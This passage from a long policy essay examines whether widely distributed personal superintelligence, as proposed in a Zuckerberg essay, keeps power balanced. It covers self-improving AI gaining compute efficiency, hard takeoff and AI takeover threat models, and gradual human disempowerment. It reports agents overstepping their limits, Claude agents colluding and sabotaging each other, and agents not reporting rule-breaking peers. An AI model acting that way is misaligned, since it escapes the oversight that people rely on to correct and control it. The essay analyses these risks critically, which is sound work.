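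Making everyone's agents equally capable also conflicts with making their failures independent. The easiest way to make the agents equal is to give everyone the same model, but then the agents' failures coincide. If people use different models, the failures are more independent, but some people have weaker agents than others.

Zuckerberg partly recognises this, and says the balance would be stronger if several leading laboratories built models with different values. But the number of independent checks would then be closer to the number of laboratories than to the number of users. It might be smaller still, because developers learn from one another. Zuckerberg writes that companies copy innovations within months, and he defends distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Distillation helps weaker companies catch up, but it can also pass one model's mistakes to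 another.

Different companies' AIs could also become disloyal for a shared reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had agents that overstepped their limits in 2026. If the cause was training that rewards finishing the task by any means, other companies that train their agents similarly should expect the same fault. An agent that had learned to treat rules as obstacles might not report another agent for breaking them.

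### When one AI gets a hundred times more from its computers

Zuckerberg himself raises an even more serious threat to the balance. He imagines a self-improving AI that finds a way to get 100 times as much intelligence as anyone else from each unit of computing power. It could match everyone else combined with just under 1% of the world's computing power. If its share is *s*, the two sides are equal when 100*s* = 1 − *s*, so *s* = 1/101.

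One AI with about 1% of the world's computers could therefore match all the others combined, which would make it the singular superintelligence that his plan is supposed to prevent.

He proposes that companies reserve most of their computing power for people's own goals. Suppose they devote 90% to people and 10% to self-improving AI. If that AI uses computing power 100 times as efficiently, its share would produce about eleven times as much intelligence as people's share. People would need 99% of the computing power to match it, and about 99.7% to direct three-quarters of the total intelligence.

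Zuckerberg says that people must direct most of the intelligence, and he proposes to achieve this by giving them control of most of the computing power. That works only if everyone gets about the same amount of intelligence from the same computing power. His remedy can still work if people's agents quickly receive whatever improvements the self-improving AI discovers, because both sides would then be equally efficient and a 90–10 split of computing power would give a 90–10 split of intelligence.

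So a great deal depends on how long the discoveries take to spread. Zuckerberg considers a two-month lead incredibly valuable. In that time, an AI whose efficiency doubles every month would become four times as efficient, and it would need a fifth of the world's computing power to match everyone else combined. An AI whose efficiency doubles every week would become 256 times as efficient in eight weeks, and it would need only 0.4%.

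Computing power isn't the same as power over people. A system with half the world's effective intelligence doesn't necessarily own half the world's factories, and thinking 100 times as much about a problem may produce only a slightly better answer. But the calculation also overstates the human side's strength, because it adds up everyone's computing power as if they were working together. Most of that power would go to separate tasks, such as planning dinners and writing invoices, while the self-improving AI could put its whole share into a single aim.

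The companies in Zuckerberg's plan would also have to keep to this split while competing. A laboratory that put 15% of its computing power into self-improvement when the others had agreed on 10% might pull ahead, and the others would want to do the same. Enforcing the limit would require inspectors or a law, and his remedy includes neither. He suggests that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at around the same time and that their systems could keep each other in check if some were benevolent, though he doubts that anyone can count on this.

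### One winner or many

The balance is less likely to last if one system can get far ahead before the others respond. Alexander thought that OpenAI's founders had overlooked this. If AI progressed slowly from below human level to above it, he expected many roughly equal AIs that people could adjust until they cooperated well, and he agreed that OpenAI's approach made most sense in that case. But AI might instead go from modest to vastly superhuman abilities in a month or so, which is called a "hard takeoff". Giving everyone an AI would then be pointless, he argued, because so little time would pass between the first useful AI and the point when "nobody 'has' the AIs at all".

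He also described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his methods, Dr. Amoral can use them immediately and skip the tests. Wide distribution then lets the most careless developer set the pace. This argument is weaker when progress is slow, because one reckless developer with a mediocre system can do only limited harm, and other people have time to respond.

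A leading AI would have another advantage because software can be copied. An AI that became the best at everything could run on every suitable computer its owner could buy, rent or steal, whereas the best surgeon in the world can operate on only one patient at a time, and training another takes more than a decade. Companies would have a strong reason to replace weaker systems with the best AI, so variety could disappear even if the AIs never came into conflict.

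But copying also helps those who are behind. They can steal a model, imitate its methods or train on its answers. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a single ruling AI with a long period of many AIs of roughly equal power, and notes that, at least until recently, most discussion has assumed a single ruler. Drexler's bounded AI services also make a world of many AIs easier to imagine, because improvements would come from many specialised systems.

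Events since 2015 favour Alexander's slow scenario. He illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. In reality, several competing companies had been steadily improving their models for years before an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof with Claude's help in November 2026.

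This is decent evidence about AI that people develop, but much weaker evidence about AI that develops itself. A two-month lead matters little when models take a year to improve substantially, but it could matter enormously if they improved that much in a week. The present rivalry is also between a few companies with enormous data centres, which is very different from billions of people checking one another.

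Open weights might spread power further, but the released models would have to be strong enough to restrain the leading systems. They would also have to be weak enough that nobody with a large data centre could overtake everyone else by setting one to improve itself. Perhaps some level of ability satisfies both conditions, but Zuckerberg doesn't say how anyone would find it or keep models at it.

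### Bargains over people's heads

Even a lasting balance of power among AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, which had ceased to exist as a state by 1795. Each of the three was strong enough to make the others careful, but Poland was too weak to stop them from settling their rivalry by taking its territory.

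Weak parties sometimes benefit when stronger ones compete. Siam, now Thailand, gave up territory to Britain and France but remained independent, partly because both wanted a buffer between their colonies. *The Polarity Problem* similarly suggests that many superintelligences are likely to be safer for humanity than one, because people are less likely to lose all their power. The comparison seems right, since people might find an ally among several superintelligences but would have nobody to turn to against a single hostile one.

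To gain one superintelligence as an ally against another, people would need something to offer it. Suppose two AIs each control 45% of the world's resources and people control the remaining 10%. If the AIs split the people's share equally, each gains 5 percentage points. People could try to prevent this by giving one AI more than 5 points to protect them, but that would leave them with less than half of what they started with. The AI might then take the rest too, unless people had some way of holding it to the agreement.

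AIs might also be good at making deals with each other, especially if they could inspect one another's workings or let a trusted third system enforce the terms. In one outcome of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario meant as a forecast, the leading American AI forms a coalition with its strongest Chinese counterpart. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides some evidence from real agents, describing experiments in which groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged each other. Anthropic thinks today's agents still struggle to treat one another as long-lived peers with goals of their own.

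Agents that can't coordinate would also be bad at colluding, which is reassuring for now. But companies want agents that cooperate well enough to run a warehouse or write a large program together. The same skill would make it easier for agents to form alliances that nobody asked for. The agents in Anthropic's experiments were all versions of Claude, so the results don't show whether agents from rival companies would be more or less willing to collude.

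Zuckerberg can answer that none of this will happen if agents stay loyal to their users. Unlike Russia and Prussia, which had their own interests, Marta's agent is supposed to serve Marta's. If every agent is loyal, a balance among agents is a balance among people, and users would accept any bargain their agents strike.

This is his best answer, and it means that having many superintelligences can't replace making each one trustworthy. Loyal agents could outnumber and restrain a few disloyal ones, but if most were disloyal, having many would give people little protection. Agents also have to know what their users want. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, agents that had talked with their users for five minutes correctly judged which of two books the user preferred only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents that had known their users longer should do better, but in a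 fast negotiation they might still often have to guess.

Loyal agents can harm outsiders too. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement to do so. For example, two petrol stations might each use an algorithm that learns to stop cutting prices because every cut starts a price war. Drivers then pay more, even though each algorithm is doing what its owner wants.

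## Who would decide if every agent obeyed its user

Suppose every agent does exactly what its user asks. Marta's assistant never deceives her or oversteps, and it stops when she tells it to. She still might not control much, because her assistant can use only the computing power its supplier allows, and other people's obedient agents are changing the world it works in.

### What the supplier keeps

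An assistant like Muse runs on computers its supplier controls. The supplier holds the weights, so Marta can't move the assistant to another company. It controls the chips, so it decides how long the assistant may work on her father's case. It writes the updates, so the assistant may behave differently next month. The supplier also sets the rules on use. If they forbid advice about experimental drugs, even an obedient assistant will have to tell her that it can't help.

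An electricity company could also cut Marta off, but regulators restrict when it may do so, and another company's electricity would work just as well. An assistant that has spent five years learning about her family is much harder to replace. If she can't take its memory with her, she will probably put up with a lot before she leaves.

On the day Zuckerberg's 2026 essay appeared, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that a balance of power among a system's users is not a balance of power over the system. Goertzel has argued for widely distributed AI for decades and agrees with Zuckerberg's stated goal. According to Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote about the responses to the essay with Claude's help, Goertzel called the arrangement "home ownership in a company town" because Meta would keep the power and distribute only access if every personal superintelligence ran on its infrastructure and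 under its licences.

Pullman, outside Chicago, was a company town whose residents made railway carriages for the firm that owned their houses. In 1893 the firm began cutting wages but did not lower rents. The residents were roughly equal with one another, but that gave them no power over their landlord. They could at least go on strike, because the firm needed their work, but the strike failed.

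The superintelligent lawyer in Zuckerberg's thought experiment has the same problem. If Marta sues a neighbour and both use Meta's agents, neither has an advantage, but if she sues Meta, her lawyer runs on the defendant's computers. Even if it is completely loyal to her, Meta could limit how much work it does or replace it before the trial.

Goertzel founded a decentralised AI network, so he has a stake in this argument. But the argument doesn't depend on Meta having bad intentions, and it would apply equally to OpenAI or Anthropic.

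### Private mode and the board

Zuckerberg's essay offers three protections that bear on Goertzel's objection: a private mode, oversight by Meta's board, and open models.

Meta compares the private mode to the encryption on WhatsApp. If it works, it removes a good deal of the supplier's power. Meta couldn't use what Marta says about her father's illness to sell her insurance, and it couldn't hand over her conversations if a government demanded them. But a company can control a service without reading what people do with it. WhatsApp can close its users' accounts or change the app even though it can't read their messages.

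Meta's board has the power to approve safety criteria and review each release, an internal check that might stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. But the directors don't answer to users, and this check gives users no say over prices, limits on use or the withdrawal of a model they have come to rely on. Zuckerberg suggests that an industry-wide version of this check would be helpful. It could protect users better if people from outside the industry ran it and it covered more than safety.

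### Bidding for intelligence

Zuckerberg says Meta will auction computing power to people who want more than the free version gives them. He says the auction will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but he doesn't set out the rules. In the simplest kind of auction, the price rises until demand matches supply, and every buyer pays that price.

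Suppose Meta has 1,000 hours of computing to sell one night. A trading firm wants 900 of them and will pay up to $30 an hour, because it expects to earn slightly more than that from each hour. Fifty families, including Marta's, want ten hours each to search for treatments for a sick relative, and can afford at most $20 an hour. The price settles at $20. The firm gets its 900 hours, ten families share the remaining 100, and forty families get nothing.

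Meta would have kept its promise about the price, because the firm pays $20 when it was willing to pay $30. The claim about value is harder to defend. Marta cares more about her father's life than the firm's owners care about one night's trading, but a bid depends on how much somebody can pay as well as how much they care. If the families had twice as much money, they could bid $40 and all fifty would get their hours.

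An equal allowance of computing for everyone, which people could spend but not sell, would come closer to measuring what people collectively value. The free version would be such an allowance, so the scheme's fairness depends on how much computing it includes, which the essay doesn't cover. If the free version gives Marta an hour of computing a day while her father's insurer buys a thousand, her agent will be less capable than the insurer's, and she can't count on it to restrain the insurer's agent.

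Goertzel also points out other exceptions to "everyone." Zuckerberg wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips, which would leave people in the targeted countries with less computing power, however much they were willing to pay. He also says the American government should potentially have "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. There may be good security reasons for both policies, but they would let some people and institutions direct much more superintelligence than others.

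### Running a model of one's own

Open weights are the best answer to Goertzel. If Marta downloads a model and runs it herself, nobody can read her requests, change the model, limit its use or take it away. Most people would never bother, but they would still benefit if many companies could host the same model. If one host raised its prices, Marta could move to another and keep the same assistant, as long as she could take its memory with her.

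Running a small model is cheap. Muse Glimmer's 30 billion parameters take up about 15 gigabytes when stored at four bits each, so the model fits on a good laptop. A laptop drawing 60 watts around the clock uses about 1.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs roughly 25 cents at American prices. A model with a trillion parameters, stored the same way, would need about 500 gigabytes, many times the memory of an ordinary home computer. Unlike a laptop, a data centre can also use thousands of chips to answer one person's question.

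The models that people can download are also not the strongest ones. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta billed Glimmer as one of the best models "of its size", a comparison with other small models. Fortune (2026) notes that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have not taken the same open approach. Meta has promised to release only "some" open models.

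If companies copy innovations within months, as Zuckerberg says, a person with an open model might be only months behind. That delay would hardly matter to a family planning its meals, but it could matter a great deal in a dispute with an insurer that had the newest model, or in defending a computer against an attack by such a model.

The owner of an open model also inherits whatever aims and habits the developer trained into it. Zuckerberg writes that foreign laboratories currently have several advantages in open models because American ones face more restrictions on training data. So an American who wanted independence from Meta might end up with a foreign laboratory's model. She could retrain it, but most users wouldn't know how, or what to look for.

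Open weights give users more freedom because the supplier can't later change the terms, but some people would still have more computing power than others.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if everyone had an excellent open model and plenty of computing power, people as a group might lose influence over how society runs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen as society hands decisions to AI little by little, without a takeover or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. They say aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

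The argument starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. Companies and governments also need people to do the work, pay taxes and staff the army. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. A person can buy a coffee on the way to work partly because somebody needs her work and pays her for it.

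If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, employers will stop paying people to do it. Money will then go mainly to whoever owns the AI, and companies will give less attention to customers who have little to spend. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers who hire people must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules, but face few such costs when they use AI. People will also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which will make them easier to replace.

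Governments might change in a similar way. A state that gets its money from taxing AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live off oil and so depend less on their citizens. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that has replaced them with machines no longer has to worry about refusals.

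These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against restrictions. If the government taxes those companies and pays everyone an income, people will depend on the government for their living even though it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people need the state to protect their interests just as it has less reason to do so.

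In the milder outcome, people become richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. In the severe one, they can't afford land, energy or even food, because AI systems put those resources to more profitable uses. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, but this is the most speculative part of their argument. Governments would have to let their citizens starve, and voters would have to tolerate the process for years beforehand.

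### Two freight brokers

A central claim in the argument is that firms which keep human oversight lose out, and an example shows when this is true. Harper's and Quill's are freight brokers, which find lorries for companies with goods to move. Each has an agent that works out 1,000 quotes a day. Quill's agent sends the quotes itself, while at Harper's an employee approves each one, which takes five minutes and costs $3 in wages.

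The agents misprice 1% of quotes, and a mistake on an ordinary load costs the firm $100. The employee catches half the mistakes, so approval saves 50 cents per quote on average. Harper's is therefore $2,500 a day worse off than Quill's, which can charge less and answers customers within a second.

Harper's could keep approval only for its large contracts, where a mistake costs $2,000.

| What the employee approves | Agent's error rate | Saved per approval | Cost per approval |
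|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loads | 1% | $0.50 | $3 |
| Large contracts | 1% | $10 | $3 |
| Large contracts, with a better agent | 0.1% | $1 | $3 |

Kulveit and colleagues' claim is too broad at present, because a broker that never checked its large contracts would lose money to one that did. But if the agent's error rate fell to a tenth of what it is now, checking those contracts would also cost more than it saved. Some checks would never save a broker money, however bad the agent was. For example, if the agent planned routes that left lorry drivers too little sleep, most of the harm would fall on the drivers and other road users.

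Both agents obeyed their owners throughout. The owner of Harper's wanted a person to approve the prices, but she gave this up because her customers were leaving. People stopped setting freight prices, although nobody had decided that they should.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. If the agent's error rate in the table stayed at 1%, Harper's could keep a person on its large contracts indefinitely. The objection is much stronger for work that needs judgment, where models were still weak in late 2026, than for work such as pricing, where a firm can measure mistakes and train the model to avoid them.

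### What people already hand over

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much people defer to today's AI, based on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

In this study, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. An AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their *potential* to disempower the user in each of these ways. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. No person read the conversations without permission, so the examples in the study are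 AI-written summaries.

| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate for severe distortion of beliefs would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. The problems were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

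Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and to say how many hours to wait before sending it, and they seemed to send the messages as written. A few came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief never expressed regret. In many of these conversations Claude was doing what the user had asked, and its obedience was part of the problem because the user had asked it to decide for them.

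Users gave more approval than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but less approval than average when they had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. So a supplier that trained its agents on immediate approval could make this kind of dependence more common without intending to.

The study has serious limits, most of which Sharma and colleagues point out. It covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show what happened to anyone later. It probably misses many harms, because people who regret following advice don't always return to say so. It doesn't compare these users with people who consulted a friend or a horoscope instead. In a separate sample of conversations that users chose to rate, problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this might reflect a change in who left ratings.

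Sharma and colleagues don't treat all deference as harmful. A person who loses the ability to steer by the stars because she has a satellite navigator is no less in charge of her journey. The results show that some people will hand over very personal decisions to a system far from superintelligent, and that they often like the outcome, but they don't show that society is handing its decisions to AI.

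### Comfortable and without influence

People could lose some kinds of power and keep others. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three ways AI could disempower people. It could hold illegitimate power over them (domination), take away their ability to build a good life (incapacitation), or cause humanity to lose its influence over the direction of civilisation (disenfranchisement).

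If Marta's assistant obeys her, it isn't dominating her. If it also keeps her father alive and pays her bills, it makes her better able to build a good life. Yet she and everyone else might gradually lose influence over what companies make, which laws are passed and where society is heading. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of disenfranchisement as the milder of two outcomes. In the more severe one, people are also incapacitated.

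Bales also explains why people don't automatically lose power when AI gains it. Illegitimate power *over* someone always disempowers that person, but legitimate power needn't, as when an honourable basketball coach directs a willing team. Gaining the power *to* do things needn't reduce anyone else's power either. A scientist who cures cancer becomes richer, and her patients can do more too. So anyone who argues from AI's growing abilities has to explain how people would lose something as a result. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that people would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

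Bales writes about AI systems that actively seize power. He concludes that AI would have to become extremely powerful to disempower humans in the most radical ways, and he considers the case for expecting such powerful AI speculative. He mentions that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to, but leaves that possibility for another paper. The argument that people would lose power gradually therefore needs its own evidence, and so far it rests mostly on economic reasoning and historical comparison.

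### Scarce computing power and new jobs

If people's influence depends on their work, losing that work would reduce their influence. Zuckerberg expects the number of jobs to grow. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed* reports that in his July 2026 op-ed he predicted more people would work in small businesses. In the essay he imagines one-person studios that design toys or furniture, and "personal biologists" who use superintelligence to develop treatments for individual patients.

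His most interesting argument is that computing power will always be finite. Using it for one thing means not using it for another, so if AI can invent extremely valuable things, it would be wasteful to use it for jobs that people already do.

Suppose an hour of computing can either earn $1,000 by helping to invent drugs or do a day's work that a bookkeeper would do for $200. The owner should leave the books to the bookkeeper, even if the machine would do them better. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is why a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs a secretary.

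If AI becomes 100 times more efficient, as Zuckerberg thinks possible, the day's bookkeeping takes 36 seconds of computing. If an hour of computing spent on inventions also earns 100 times as much, those 36 seconds are still worth $1,000, and the bookkeeper keeps her job. But if the best ideas have already been used, or new drugs are waiting for trials, an hour might earn only $10,000. The 36 seconds are then worth $100, and the bookkeeper has to accept less than half her old pay or lose her job.

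Scarce computing power can protect jobs, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that people could live on. Zuckerberg's argument works best if valuable inventions never run short. He claims that the number of inventions is unlimited, but a great many of them could be barely worth making.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with his promise to give superintelligence to everyone. The bookkeeper keeps her job only while computing power is very valuable for other uses, and the buyers who want it for those uses will bid up its price in the auction. If it became cheap enough for everyone to have plenty, it would also be cheap enough to do her job.

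He is right that people have always found new work before, and that nobody can list the jobs of the future. If people find new work again, employers and governments will still need them, and one of the main steps in the gradual argument fails. But earlier machines replaced particular skills, so people could move to work the machines couldn't do. Superintelligence would by definition be better than people at nearly all cognitive work, including most of the new jobs. People might keep work in which customers want a human being, such as coaching a child's football team, but it is unclear whether there would be enough of it to give them much bargaining power.

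### Handing decisions over by choice

Another reply is that people who delegate are exercising control. When Marta hires an accountant, she is making a decision about her taxes, and she would be less free if the law forbade her to hire one. The same seems true when she lets an AI assistant manage her savings. People who enjoy choosing investments can still choose their own, and everyone else can spend the time on other things.

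This is convincing as long as she can reverse the decision without serious loss. She can dismiss the accountant next year and do her own taxes, though it will take her longer. The owner of Harper's also chose her agent freely, but now that her competitors use agents too, she would go bankrupt if she dismissed hers and went back to having people set prices.

Many free choices can also add up to an outcome that nobody chose. Suppose the families in a small town each buy a car, all for good reasons. The bus company loses its passengers and closes the route, and an old woman who doesn't drive can no longer get to the shops. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar with AI, as more of social life comes to require it. They compare this with the legal system, which most people can't deal with without a lawyer.

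Losing the bus isn't a reason to ban cars, since the town could pay for a bus and most people might still prefer having cars. But somebody has to be able to make that decision for the whole town, which families can't do through their own purchases. The reply therefore shows that delegation is often harmless to the person who delegates, but it leaves open whether people together can still change course.

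### What laws and votes could keep for people

A law can solve the problem that defeated Harper's. If every freight broker in the country must have a person approve large contracts, they all pay the $3 and none gains by skipping it. Kulveit and colleagues propose rules of this kind, along with limits on what AI systems may own and taxes on the revenue they generate. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries without it may grow richer and more powerful.

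A foreign broker could undercut both Harper's and Quill's, but countries have long kept costly rules despite this danger, including bans on child labour, and they can refuse to let in companies that break them. Evasion at home is probably a bigger problem. A law can require a person's signature, but it can't easily make her read the contract, and when the agent is much more capable than she is, reading it may not help.

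Laws that reserve a decision for people work better when the reason is that the decision is theirs to make, even if a machine might make it more accurately. Jury verdicts, parliamentary votes and a patient's consent to surgery are examples. Having better forecasts doesn't entitle a company to vote in an election, and competition between firms puts little direct pressure on such rules.

Votes also have the advantage that everyone gets the same number, unlike anything else in Zuckerberg's plan. The trading firm can outbid Marta for computing power, but it can't buy her vote. If enough people wanted a larger free allowance, a right to move an assistant's memory to another company, or a person involved in every benefits appeal, they could elect a government that required it.

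Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments respect votes partly because they need voters' work and taxes. But governments are reluctant to cut pensions, even though most pensioners no longer work and many receive far more from the state than they pay in. This suggests that votes can protect people the economy doesn't need. Norway has also stayed democratic with a great deal of oil money, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and both its government and its pensioners still rely on millions of people who work. There has never been a democracy that hardly needed its voters' work or taxes.

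Voters would also depend on AI to understand what they were voting on. Kulveit and colleagues warn that politicians may keep their formal powers while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass and then draft the text. But an obedient agent could read a 900-page bill, tell Marta how it would affect her father, and help her find others who objected. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests among the ways to strengthen human influence. Zuckerberg's personal agents could therefore be part of the remedy, provided people use them to take part in politics as well as to avoid it.

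People can demand such laws most effectively while companies need their work and governments need their taxes. If they wait until they have lost that bargaining power, they will depend on institutions with less reason to listen.
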